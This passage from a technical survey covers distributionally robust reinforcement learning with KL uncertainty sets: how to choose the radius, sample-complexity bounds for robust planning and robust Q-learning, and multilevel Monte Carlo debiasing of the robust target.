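The estimate can be too low only if the true model q is outside the set, so that D(p‖q) > r. By Sanov's theorem, the probability of such frequencies is at most

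(n + 1)^d exp(−rn),

where d is the number of outcomes. Now suppose that some other estimate is lower at particular frequencies p. Then there is a model q with D(p‖q) < r whose true cost is above that estimate. Under q, frequencies close to p occur with a probability of roughly exp(−n D(p‖q)), and by continuity the rival estimate is too low whenever they do. Its errors therefore vanish more slowly than the required rate.

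In this theory the radius is a rate of decay rather than a fixed confidence level. It doesn't shrink as the data accumulate, so the estimate remains pessimistic even with unlimited data. Kuhn and colleagues report that Bennouna and Van Parys restore convergence to the true optimum by requiring a slower decay. A planner who only wants 95% confidence can use a radius proportional to 1/n.

Sanov's bound also holds for every sample size, whereas Iyengar's rule is only an approximation for large samples. But Sanov's bound requires much more data. For a radius of 0.1, it guarantees 95% confidence after 127 observations with two outcomes and about 9,150 with 100 outcomes, compared with 19 and 616 under Iyengar's rule.

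The optimality result assumes independent data and a one-off decision, and it does not apply to the KL ball. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* (2021) extends the approach to observations from a single path of a Markov chain. It assumes that the transition probabilities are all positive and do not change over time, and the planner still makes one decision. The divergence is the average relative entropy across the rows of the transition matrix, weighted by how often the chain visits each state. Rarely visited states therefore have looser limits, as they do under Iyengar's rule, but a single radius bounds the average over all rows, so the set is not rectangular.

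*Asymptotic Optimality in Data-Driven Decision Making* (2025) considers data from several similar but not identical sources. Each candidate model has a neighbourhood of radius R, and the data may come from any model in it. The method measures the relative entropy from the data to the closest model in the neighbourhood. R therefore describes real differences between environments, while a separate limit on relative entropy handles sampling error.

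The sum of two relative-entropy radii may be too small to cover both sources of error, because relative entropy does not satisfy the triangle inequality. For small radii, the square roots roughly add, so a planner who allows 0.05 for sampling error and 0.05 for a change of environment may need a combined radius of about 0.2.

### Tuning the radius in practice

In recent experiments, researchers often choose the radius by testing several values. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports such a test on hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Policies were trained on a fixed dataset, using radii from 1 to 50, then tested at three noise levels. A small radius was enough at the lowest noise level, 0.05. At the highest, 0.2, a radius of 1 performed worse, and increasing it to 20 or 50 restored performance.

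*Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2025) finds a similar benefit for a predictive controller. Increasing the radius up to a tuned value consistently lowered the long-run cost across training datasets. A small enough radius gave the same results as a non-robust controller. With the tuned radius, the robust controller had a lower median cost than a benchmark controller with full information, but its costs varied much more across tests.

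These experiments support using a larger radius when the mismatch is larger, but the best values depend on the task. Tuning the radius also requires a test environment that resembles deployment. Choosing the radius that works best at a noise level of 0.2, for example, means guessing that deployment will be about that noisy.

The radius can also vary with current conditions. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict a high quantile of the forecast error, which serves as the radius. For the 95th percentile, the training loss is 0.95 for each unit by which the error exceeds the radius and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls below it. The method then adjusts the radius to improve decisions. A penalty on size keeps the radius from growing too large, and the quantile loss keeps it from shrinking toward zero.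 The method does not use KL balls, but a planner could similarly give larger radii to states where the nominal model has predicted badly.

Without a suitable test environment, the planner can translate the radius into probabilities and ask someone who knows the system. An engineer may not know whether a relative entropy of 0.087 is plausible but can judge whether the breakdown rate could rise from 30% to 50% at the new site.

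## How many samples a robust policy requires

Suppose the factory has a simulator of its machine. The real machine may behave differently, so the planner wants a policy that does well over a KL ball around the simulator. Running the simulator more often does not make it more accurate, so the ball's radius δ stays fixed. But the planner does not know the simulator's transition probabilities and has to estimate them from its output. Most of the theory on learning robust policies is about how many simulated transitions the planner needs.

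### The task and the ordinary rate

A generative model is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the planner requests. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Draw N next states for every state and action, N|S||A| in total, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.
2. Use the observed frequencies as the nominal model.
3. Run robust value iteration with a KL ball of radius δ around each set of frequencies.

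The resulting policy is ε-optimal if, in every state, its robust value is within ε of the best possible. Both values are now computed with balls centred on the simulator's true probabilities. The sample complexity is the number of draws needed to achieve this with high probability. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ).

Without robustness, the answer is known up to constants and logarithms:

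|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²).

Some problems require this many draws with any method. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, with values of up to 100, the formula gives a million draws for each state-action pair.

A simple argument gives a number of samples, N, that grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). Values range up to 1/(1 − γ), so the estimate of one expected next value has a standard error of about 1/((1 − γ)√N). Repeating this error in every period multiplies it by another 1/(1 − γ). Setting the result equal to ε and solving for N gives 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²).

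The third power arises because the next value cannot be highly variable at every step. The total discounted reward lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so its variance is at most 1/(4(1 − γ)²). By the law of total variance, this variance is a discounted sum of the variances at the individual transitions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the accumulated standard deviations to about (1 − γ)^(−3/2) instead of (1 − γ)^(−2).

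### Earlier upper bounds

The robust update contains −λ log E_p[exp(−V/λ)], and the logarithm magnifies errors when the expectation inside it is small. Values can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so the expectation can be as small as exp(−1/((1 − γ)λ)). A proof that allows for this smallest value gives a bound with an exponential factor. According to the comparison in Wang and colleagues' 2026 paper, the earliest bounds contain the factor exp(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99. Panaganti and Kalathil obtained such a bound in 2022, and in 2023 they and Xu reduced its dependence on the number of states.

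Bounding the relative error of the observed frequencies replaces the exponential factor with powers of 1/p_min. Suppose that every observed frequency is within 25% of the true probability. Then the estimated expectation of any nonnegative function, including exp(−V/λ) for every λ, is also within 25% of the truth. The error in the logarithm is at most 4/3 of the relative error, however small the expectation is. By a Chernoff bound, the frequencies are this accurate with high probability once N exceeds a constant times 1/p_min times a logarithmic factor.

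Some of the resulting bounds still grew without limit as δ approached zero, although the problem then approaches the ordinary one. One way for this to happen is through λ, which can be as large as the spread of the values divided by δ. But when λ is large, exp(−V/λ) is almost constant, so λ times its sampling error stays bounded. Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved the rate

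|S||A| / (p_min (1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

for every positive radius. Here one factor of (1 − γ)^(−2) comes from the range of the values and the other from the accumulation of errors over time. The factor 1/p_min allows for the most that the adversary can multiply a probability.

The next table compares these bounds with the ordinary rate. The last column gives values for γ = 0.99, p_min = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and 100 states, ignoring constants and logarithms.

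| Upper bound | Multiple of the ordinary rate | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Panaganti and Kalathil (2022) | \|S\| exp(1/(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ) | 3 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022) | \|S\| / (p_min² (1 − γ)) | 10⁸ |
| Shi and Chi (2022) | 1 / (p_min δ (1 − γ)) | 10⁵ |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | 1 / (p_min (1 − γ)) | 10⁴ |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | see below | 96 |

Li and colleagues' rate also holds when all actions in a state share one relative-entropy budget. The best earlier bound for that case grew with |S|²|A|². Shared budgets are harder to analyse because the best policy may randomise. The earlier proof covered the space of randomised policies with a fine grid, while Li and colleagues bound the error for all policies at once.

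Their experiments support parts of the rate. In an inventory problem with γ = 0.9, the error fell in proportion to 1/√N. In a second problem, they varied the number of states or actions from 10 to 1,000 with N fixed, and the error grew no faster than the logarithm of |S||A|. Neither experiment varied p_min or γ, the two quantities in which the competing bounds differ most.

### Why rare successors matter

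Suppose δ is 0.1 and an action leads to a state worth 100 or, with small probability, to a state worth 0. If the bad state has probability 0.001, the adversary can raise it to 0.0375. If it has probability 0.002, the adversary can raise it to 0.0456. Increasing the probability from 0.001 to 0.002 therefore lowers the ordinary expectation by 0.1 and the robust expectation by 0.8.

The table shows roughly how many draws bring the standard error of each expectation down to 0.1.

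| Probability of the bad state | Worst-case probability | Draws, ordinary expectation | Draws, robust expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.257 | 90,000 | 212,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 9,900 | 108,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.037 | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.023 | 100 | 170,000 |

As the bad state becomes rarer, the ordinary expectation gets much easier to estimate but the robust one does not. The robust estimate goes from needing about 2 times as many draws as the ordinary one to about 1,700 times as many, even though the number it needs hardly changes over this range. That number eventually grows, reaching about 1.6 million when the bad state has a probability of one in a million. A factor of 1/p_min therefore describes the number of draws better for extremely rare successors than for moderately rare ones, where the omitted logarithms offset much of that factor.

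The planner may also never observe a rare successor. With 100,000 draws, the chance of missing a one-in-a-million outcome is about 90%. The ordinary expectation is then wrong by only 0.0001, but the robust expectation is too high by 1.2, because every distribution in a KL ball around the observed frequencies gives the missing state zero probability. No fixed number of draws protects against this for every possible p_min. Li and colleagues cite a result by Si and coauthors that, without a lower limit on p_min, the error can shrink as slowly as N^(−1/β) for any β ≥ 2. At β = 4, halving the error takes 16 times as many draws, compared with four times as many at β = 2.

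### The 2026 upper bounds

Wang and colleagues derive upper bounds that depend on the radius. For δ up to 1, the number of draws is at most of order

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) × ( min{ exp(2δ/p_min), 1 + 2√δ/p_min, 2/p_min } + √δ/(1 − γ) ).

For δ between 1 and the collapse threshold log(1/p_min), it is at most of order

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) × ( 1/p_min + e^δ/(1 − γ) ).

When δ is below both (1 − γ)² and p_min, the expression in brackets is bounded by a constant, and the bound reduces to the ordinary rate. This had not been proved before. But this range of δ is narrow. At γ = 0.99 it ends at 0.0001 or lower, so the adversary can raise a breakdown probability of 0.3 to at most about 0.306.

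The proof extends the total-variance argument to the robust problem. Let q be the worst-case distribution, and let h(x) = q(x)/p(x) be the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of x. The error in one robust update is about λ times the standard deviation of h under p, divided by √N. The total-variance argument concerns the variance of V, so it does not yet apply to this error.

The link between them is that h is proportional to exp(−V/λ). A small change in V changes h by −h/λ times that change, so multiplying by λ removes λ from the expression. Let m be the worst-case expectation of V. At V = m, the multiplier h equals e^δ, and the mean-value theorem gives

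λ² Var_p(h) ≤ E_p[ h² (V − m)² ] + e^(2δ) E_p[ (V − m)² ].

Since p(x)h(x) = q(x), the first term equals E_q[h(V − m)²], which is at most H Var_q(V), where H is the largest value of h. In the second term, Pinsker's inequality allows a switch from p to q at a cost of at most √(δ/2)/(1 − γ)². For δ up to 1, this gives, apart from constants,

λ² Var_p(h) ≤ (H + 1) Var_q(V) + √δ/(1 − γ)².

The value function satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation under its worst-case model, so the total-variance argument applies to Var_q(V). The first term therefore contributes H/((1 − γ)³ε²) draws per state and action. The argument does not reduce the second term, which contributes √δ/((1 − γ)⁴ε²).

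The three expressions in the minimum are upper bounds on H. No probability can exceed one, so H is at most 1/p_min. By Pinsker's inequality, the adversary can raise a single probability by at most √(δ/2), so H is at most 1 + √(δ/2)/p_min. Working directly with the relative entropy gives exp(1 + δ/p_min), which is the tightest of the three when δ is small compared with p_min.

The planner computes V from the same draws that determine the frequencies, so the standard concentration inequalities do not apply directly. For each state, Wang and colleagues therefore build an auxiliary problem in which the system never leaves that state, whose value is fixed at θ. The value function of this problem does not depend on the draws from that state. One value of θ reproduces the planner's value function, so proving the inequality on a fine grid of θ and λ is enough.

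### Problems that are hard to learn

A lower bound comes from two problems that produce nearly the same data but require different actions. In Wang and colleagues' first construction, the planner starts in a state that earns nothing and tries to reach a state that earns 1 at every step forever. Two actions differ slightly in their probability of leaving the first state, and the planner does not know which is better.

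Suppose the escape probabilities are 0.105 and 0.100, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1.

| | Better action | Worse action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape probability | 0.105 | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| Ordinary value | 91.2 | 90.8 | 0.4 |
| Worst-case escape probability | 0.0022 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| Robust value | 17.9 | 8.4 | 9.5 |

Identifying the better action with 95% probability takes about 20,000 draws per action. A planner who accepts a loss of 1 needs to tell the actions apart in the robust problem but not in the ordinary one.

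The adversary's relative-entropy budget is almost large enough to prevent escape entirely, so the worst case is very sensitive to the nominal probability. The worst-case probability of staying also exceeds γ for both actions, so the expected wait for an escape is longer than the planner's effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) periods. In this range, a small change in the staying probability changes the value by at least 2,500 times that amount. No outcome in the example is rare, so a robust problem can be hard even when p_min is large.

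Wang and colleagues' second construction does use a rare outcome. Each action leads permanently to a good or a bad state, and the probability of the bad state is either p_min or slightly more. The difficulty comes from the sensitivity shown in the table of rare successors. Together, the two constructions show that, for δ from 1 − γ up to the collapse threshold, some problems need at least of order

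|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) × max{ 1, δe^δ/(1 − γ), δ²(1 − γ)/p_min }

draws, with logarithms omitted. The second construction requires p_min to be at most 1/8. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, its term is the largest only if p_min is below about 0.00001. For δ below 1 − γ, the best known lower bound is still the ordinary rate, which Shi and Chi proved for this range.

### Above the collapse threshold

Once δ reaches log(1/p_min), the robust problem becomes worst-path planning, and the planner has to know only which transitions are possible. The rate becomes

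|S||A| / p_min,

with no dependence on ε or the horizon apart from logarithms. Wang and colleagues take it from earlier work on worst-path planning.

With 100 states, 10 actions and p_min = 0.01, about 1,450 draws per state and action are enough to see every possible successor with 95% probability. Worst-path planning then gives the exact answer. Fewer than about 1/p_min draws can be useless. For example, if one action always leads to a good state and another leads to a bad state with probability p_min, the two look the same until the bad state appears in the sample. At γ = 0.99, however, their robust values are 99 and 0, respectively.

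At γ = 0.99, p_min = 0.01 and ε = 1, the upper bound is about 10¹⁰ draws per state and action when the radius is just below the threshold, and about 100 when it is above. This drop is not a strong reason to choose a larger radius.

A planner who keeps using robust value iteration needs a radius slightly larger than the threshold. The observed frequency of the rarest successor may be below p_min, and if it is, the ball around the observed frequencies has not yet collapsed at the threshold. Wang and colleagues' guarantee for this algorithm therefore starts at log(4/(3p_min)), 0.29 above the threshold.

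### How far apart the bounds are

For γ = 0.99, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the upper bound's three expressions for H are about 5 × 10⁸, 64 and 200, so the minimum is 64. Adding √δ/(1 − γ), or 32, gives 96. The lower bound's terms are 1, 11 and 0.01. A robust policy therefore costs between about 11 and 96 times as many draws as an ordinary one in the hardest cases. At other radii, the same formulas give:

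| Radius δ | Lower bound, multiple of the ordinary rate | Upper bound, multiple of the ordinary rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 96 |
| 1 | 272 | 300 |

Part of the gap at radius 0.1 arises because the upper bound is loose. A KL ball of this radius lets the adversary multiply a probability of 0.01 by at most 8, and larger probabilities by less. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser limit of 23, and the theorem uses 64. With the exact figure of 8, the total would be about 40.

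When p_min is at least 1 − γ, as here, the bounds differ by at most a factor of order (1 − γ)^(−1/2), with the largest gap at δ = 1 − γ. Nobody has shown whether the robust problem requires more samples than the ordinary one when the radius is between (1 − γ)² and 1 − γ.

The gap can be much larger when some successors are rarer. Under Wang and colleagues' formulas, it can even exceed their stated limit, which is of the order of max{1/(1 − γ), (1 − γ)/p_min}. For γ = 0.99, p_min = 0.00001 and δ = 0.009, that limit is 1,000, but the upper bound is about 19,000 times the lower bound, which equals the ordinary rate.

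These comparisons ignore constants and logarithms, which are very large. When they are included, the earlier case with δ = 0.1, with 100 states, 10 actions, 95% confidence and ε = 0.01, has a lower bound of about 400,000 draws per state and action and an upper bound of about 10²⁰. The theorems describe how the required number of samples grows with γ, δ and p_min, but a planner cannot use them to decide how long to run a simulator. Wang and colleagues report no experiments and leave simulations to future work.

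### Total variation and chi-square sets

Robustness does not always increase the number of draws. For total variation balls, Shi and coauthors established the rate

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)² ε²) × min{ 1/δ, 1/(1 − γ) },

which is never above the ordinary one. At γ = 0.99 and a total variation radius of 0.1, it is a tenth of the ordinary rate. Clavier and coauthors found the same rate for sets based on general L_p norms.

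A total variation adversary can add outcomes that the nominal model rules out, so from any state it can send the system to the worst state with probability about δ. The values of any two states therefore differ by at most about 1/δ, which makes them easier to estimate. A KL adversary can send the system only to states that are possible under the nominal model, so the values can still differ by as much as 1/(1 − γ).

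A KL ball of radius 0.1 lies inside a total variation ball of radius 0.22. Yet in the hardest cases, the number of samples required is at least 11 times the ordinary rate for the KL ball and about a twentieth of that rate for the total variation ball. KL balls are therefore hard to learn because the worst case depends so strongly on the probabilities the planner has to estimate, not because of their size.

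Chi-square balls resemble KL balls more closely. Shi and coauthors' lower bound is the ordinary rate multiplied by 1 + δ/(1 − γ), and their upper bound is the ordinary rate multiplied by 1 + max{δ, √δ}/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, these factors are 11 and about 33. Neither bound contains p_min, so a chi-square set has much better guarantees than a KL set for problems with very rare successor states.

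### Long-run average rewards

Some planners care about the average reward per period over an indefinite future, without discounting. Chen, Wang and Si (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first finite-sample guarantees for the robust version of this problem. Their rate for KL balls is

|S||A| t_mix² / ε²,

compared with |S||A| t_mix/ε² without robustness. The mixing time t_mix is the number of periods after which the starting state has little influence on where the system is, whichever policy the planner follows. A system that mixes in 10 periods would therefore need about 10 times as many draws for a robust policy.

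The guarantee requires the nominal system to settle into a single long-run pattern under every policy, and the radius to be small enough that every model in the ball does too. Without this limit on the radius, the adversary may be able to cut off part of the system, and the usual Bellman equation for the average reward no longer holds.

Chen and colleagues give two algorithms. One solves a discounted problem with a discount factor close to one, chosen so that the error from discounting matches the sampling error. The other modifies every model in the uncertainty set so that the system jumps to a fixed "anchor" state with a small probability in each period. With a suitable jump probability, both give the same result, and neither requires knowledge of the mixing time.

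They also improve the discounted rate for systems that mix quickly, from (1 − γ)^(−4) to t_mix²(1 − γ)^(−2). At γ = 0.99 and t_mix = 10, this is a hundredfold reduction. Their comparison of rates omits p_min, even for earlier results that contain it, so these rates do not imply that rare successors no longer increase the number of samples required.

### Large and continuous state spaces

All the rates so far grow with the number of states, so they give no useful bound for a robot arm whose position and speed vary continuously. In *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces*, Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues (2023) assume that the next state is a smooth function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise. They estimate the function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives the uncertainty of its estimate at each point. At every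 step, their algorithm queries the simulator at the state and action where this uncertainty is greatest.

The number of draws then depends on how complicated the function can be, not on the number of states. But for KL balls, the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), as the first bounds for finite problems did. The later improvements do not carry over directly, because a continuous distribution has no smallest positive probability to use as p_min. Ramesh and colleagues prove only an upper bound, so the problem itself may not require the exponential factor.

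## Q-learning without a model, and the bias of estimated logarithms

The methods in the previous section first estimate the transition probabilities and then plan. Q-learning skips the estimated model. It stores one number Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Each time the simulator returns a next state s′, the learner updates

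Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r(s, a) + γ max over b of Q(s′, b) ],

where the step size α shrinks over time. The term in square brackets is called the target. A single target may be far off, but its average over s′ is exactly what the Bellman equation asks for, so the errors cancel over many updates. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, Q-learning stores 100,000 numbers, while a full transition model can have a billion.

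### Why the robust target is too high

The dual formula for the robust update contains the term −λ log E_p[ exp(−V/λ) ], and a learner without a model has to estimate the expectation from samples. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the log of a sample average is too low on average, and the minus sign makes the estimated term too high. Maximising over λ adds to the error because it favours values of λ whose estimates happen to be too high. Both errors make the estimate less pessimistic and weaken the protection the planner wanted.

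With a single sample, the robust target gives no protection. The observed frequencies put probability 1 on the sampled state, and a KL ball around them contains no other distribution, so the robust target equals the ordinary one. *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same happens for a whole family of divergences. In the factory example, a planner who used this target would learn the nominal values and run the machine hard.

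More samples per update reduce the bias gradually. In the running example, an action leads to a value of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, and the radius is 0.1. With two samples, both land in the good state with probability 0.81, which gives an estimate of 10, and both land in the bad state with probability 0.01, which gives 0. With the remaining probability of 0.18, the observed frequencies are one half each and the worst-case expectation is 2.80. The average estimate is 8.1 + 0.18 × 2.80, or about 8.60.

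| Samples per update | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 8.60 |
| 4 | 8.28 |
| 8 | 7.96 |
| 100 | 7.45 |
| Correct value | 7.43 |

The bias here is about 2/n for large samples. Shrinking the step size does not remove it, because every target has the same bias. The bias also compounds, since each Q-value is used to compute the targets of others. A bias of b in every expected next value can shift the final values by as much as γb/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.9 a bias of 0.02 can grow to 0.18.

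### An unbiased target from a random number of samples

Multilevel Monte Carlo removes the bias by estimating the correction that infinitely many samples would make. Liu and coauthors brought the technique to robust Q-learning in 2022. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, use the following version, with a parameter g between 0 and 1:

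1. Draw a random level N, which equals n with probability g(1 − g)ⁿ.
2. Draw 2^(N+1) next states from the simulator.
3. Compute the worst-case expectation from all of these samples, then from the odd-numbered and the even-numbered half separately. Subtract the average of the two half-sample results from the full-sample result.
4. Divide this difference by the probability of the level drawn in step 1.
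5. Add the value of the first sampled state.

To see why this works, let F_n be the average estimate from 2ⁿ samples, so that F_0 = 9, F_1 = 8.60 and F_2 = 8.28 in the example. At level n, the difference in step 3 averages F_(n+1) − F_n. Dividing by the level's probability cancels the chance of drawing that level, so the correction averages

(F_1 − F_0) + (F_2 − F_1) + (F_3 − F_2) + …

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the limit of F_n, which is the correct value, minus F_0. The first sampled state adds back F_0 on average. In the example, the sum 9 − 0.40 − 0.32 − 0.32 − … converges to 7.43.

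Individual targets can be negative, even though no state is worth less than zero. Suppose g is 5/8, the level is 0 and the two samples are one good and one bad state. The difference is 2.80 − 5 = −2.20, and dividing by 0.625 gives −3.52. The target is then 6.48 if the good state came first and −3.52 if the bad state did.

### What the level distribution costs

Each level needs twice as many samples as the one below it, so the expected number of samples is finite only if the probabilities fall by more than half from one level to the next, which requires g > 1/2. The expected number is then 2g/(2g − 1), which is five at g = 5/8.

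A finite variance limits how large g can be, because the estimator divides the difference at a rare level by a small probability. If the worst-case expectation depends smoothly on the nominal probabilities, the sampling errors of the two halves nearly cancel the error of the full sample. The squared difference then shrinks by a factor of four per level, and the variance is finite if g < 3/4. Without smoothness, it may shrink only by a factor of two per level, and a finite variance would require g < 1/2, where the expected number of samples is infinite.

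Liu and coauthors chose g below 1/2. Their algorithm therefore needs infinitely many samples per update in expectation, and they proved convergence only in the limit. Wang and colleagues move g into the range between 1/2 and 3/4 and prove the first finite bound for robust Q-learning without a model. The expected number of samples is at most of order

|S||A| / ( p_min⁶ δ⁴ (1 − γ)⁵ ε² ),

where ε is now the allowed error in the Q-values. Their adversary can also distort random rewards, within a separate ball of the same radius, so p_min includes the smallest reward probability.

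The bound requires 1 − e^(−δ) ≤ p_min/2, which for small radii means δ below about p_min/2. This condition ensures smoothness by avoiding the kink in the worst-case expectation at the collapse threshold, where the total probability of the lowest-valued successors equals e^(−δ). Unless all successors have the same value, that total is at most 1 − p_min, and the condition keeps e^(−δ) at least p_min/2 above it. With p_min = 0.1, the largest permitted radius is 0.051, so the theorem does not cover the running example. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the restriction is unnecessary.

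In their experiments, the method performed better than the bound guarantees. On a four-state problem designed to be hard for ordinary Q-learning, they regressed the logarithm of the error on log(1 − γ) and found slopes between −2.01 and −2.03. This suggests that the number of samples grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), not the fifth. In an inventory problem with δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.7, the error fell roughly like one over the square root of the number of samples, and the method beat Liu and coauthors' version at every error level. The theorem permits a radius of only about 0.065 in that problem, so the results at δ = 0.5 support the conjecture.

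### Accepting a small bias

A simpler alternative is to use a fixed batch of n samples in every update and keep n large enough for the bias not to matter. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, analyse this method for radii below p_min/24. After k updates, the error is at most of order

1/((1 − γ)³ k) + 1/(p_min³ (1 − γ)² n) + 1/(p_min (1 − γ)^(5/2) √(nk)),

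apart from logarithms. The middle term comes from the bias. Because it shrinks like 1/n, a batch size and a number of updates that both grow like 1/ε are enough, and the total nk grows like 1/ε². If the bias shrank only like 1/√n, the batch would have to grow like 1/ε² and the total like 1/ε³. The resulting rate is |S||A| / (p_min³ (1 − γ)⁵ ε²). It does not blow up as δ approaches zero, unlike the multilevel bound.

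Their second algorithm improves the dependence on the horizon by variance reduction, which Wainwright had introduced for ordinary Q-learning. It works in epochs. At the start of each epoch, the learner takes the current estimate q̂ and computes its robust update once, using a large sample. Within the epoch, small batches estimate only how the update changes as the Q-values move away from q̂:

target for q = (small-batch update of q) − (small-batch update of q̂) + (large-sample update of q̂).

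The first two terms use the same samples, so most of their sampling error cancels while q is still close to q̂. The large sample quadruples in size each epoch, and the error bound halves. At γ = 0.99, seven epochs reduce an error of up to 100 to less than 1. The number of samples falls to |S||A| / (p_min³ (1 − γ)⁴ ε²) for ε up to 1. The number needed by ordinary Q-learning without variance reduction also grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), while the number for Wainwright's variance-reduced version grows with only the third.

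Wang and colleagues compared the three methods on the four-state problem at γ = 0.6 and 0.7. The variance-reduced method had the smallest errors. The plain batch method did slightly worse on average than the multilevel one, but the multilevel method's error curve was much rougher. Both new methods still converged at the expected 1/√n rate with γ at 0.93 and 0.95 and a radius of 0.1, far above the theorem's limit. In a separate two-state problem, the number of samples needed for a given error hardly changed once the radius was below 0.01, as the theory predicts.

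### Truncating the levels

Wang, Zou and Wang (2024) return to the multilevel estimator in *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* and drop the restriction on the radius. They set g to exactly 1/2 and set a maximum level. If the random level exceeds this maximum, the learner uses the ordinary one-sample target without a correction.

At g = 1/2, each level adds exactly one sample to the expected number, because doubling the sample size offsets halving the probability. Each level also adds at most a roughly constant amount to the variance, even without smoothness. Both totals therefore grow only in proportion to the number of levels. The sum of corrections now stops at a highest level M, so the target has the same bias as a batch of 2^(M+1) samples. With M = 6 in the running example, the batch has 128 samples and its average is within 0.02 of the correct value.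 The expected number of samples is eight, with seven for the levels and one for the base estimate, which uses a separate draw.

Wang, Zou and Wang let the highest level M grow with the number of updates T, so that 2^M is at least T². With a million updates, M is about 40 and an update uses about 42 samples per state and action on average. But one update in a million, on average, reaches level 20 or higher and needs at least two million samples at once. With a slow simulator, such an update would cause a noticeable delay, even though the average number of samples is modest.

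For KL balls of any radius, the paper's rate is |S||A| / (p_min² (1 − γ)⁵ ε²). It also gives the first finite bounds of this type for total variation and chi-square sets, and those bounds do not contain p_min. The main text contains no experiments.

Later summaries misstate some of these rates. The original 2023 multilevel bound has p_min⁶ and δ⁴. Wang, Zou and Wang omit δ⁴ in both a table and the text, and they give the exponent of p_min as six in the table but five in the text. The 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues also omits δ⁴, and it lists the truncated method with a factor of 1/p_min instead of the original theorem's 1/p_min².

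The next table uses the rates from the original papers. The last column compares them with the ordinary rate, |S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²), for γ = 0.99, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.0004. All the theorems apply at this radius δ.

| Method | Rate, without the factor \|S\|\|A\|/ε² | Largest radius | Multiple of the ordinary rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel | 1 / (p_min⁶ δ⁴ (1 − γ)⁵) | about p_min/2 | 4 × 10²⁹ |
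| Fixed batch | 1 / (p_min³ (1 − γ)⁵) | p_min/24 | 10¹⁰ |
| Variance-reduced | 1 / (p_min³ (1 − γ)⁴) | p_min/24 | 10⁸ |
| Truncated multilevel | 1 / (p_min² (1 − γ)⁵) | none | 10⁸ |

The 2026 model-based bound from the previous section gives a multiple of about 3 for the same problem. Most of this difference probably comes from the proofs rather than the algorithms, since the experiments show no gap close to a factor of 10⁸. Wang and colleagues expect that their sharper model-based analysis can be adapted to model-free methods, but nobody has done this yet.

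### Averaging before taking the logarithm

All the methods so far draw several next states from the simulator for the same state and action. A robot that learns while it moves cannot do this, because it sees only one transition before its state changes. It can still avoid the bias by keeping a running average of the quantity inside the logarithm and taking the logarithm only of that average.

This is easiest when λ is fixed, as in the penalty problem. Instead of Q, the learner stores an estimate Z(s, a) of E_p[exp(−v/λ)]. Since v(s) is the maximum over actions of r(s, a) − γλ log Z(s, a), the Bellman equation becomes

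Z(s, a) = E_p[ min over b of exp(−r(s′, b)/λ) Z(s′, b)^γ ].

The right-hand side is now an ordinary expectation with no logarithm, so a single sampled next state gives an unbiased target. In the running example with λ = 8.81, the target is 0.321 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 0.389, and −8.81 log 0.389 is the correct certainty equivalent, 8.31.

Learning Z is numerically difficult. Suppose λ is 1 and an action always leads to a state worth 50. The correct Z is exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². If the learner starts with all values at zero, its first target is 1. With step sizes of 1/n, that target still contributes a millionth to the average after a million updates, so the estimated value is log(1,000,000), or 13.8, instead of 50. Getting close to 50 would take more than 10²¹ updates. With a constant step size of 0.01, the first target's contribution would become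 negligible after about 5,000 updates, but the estimate would stay noisy no matter how long the learner ran. Starting with values that are too high works better, because the early targets are then too small to affect the average much.

Small values of λ also cause the underflow described earlier for bisection. The lowest successor value is not known in advance, so the learner cannot subtract it and has to adjust its baseline as the estimates change. The update is a contraction in log Z but not in Z, so convergence proofs need some care.

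### Learning the multiplier as well

For a ball of fixed radius, the learner also has to find the best multiplier for each state and action. Liang and colleagues do this along a single trajectory, using running averages that change at three different speeds. Their method covers the Cressie–Read family of divergences, which has a parameter k. Chi-square is the case k = 2, and relative entropy is the limit as k approaches 1. The worst-case expectation is

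max over η of { η − c ( E_p[ max(η − V, 0)^m ] )^(1/m) },

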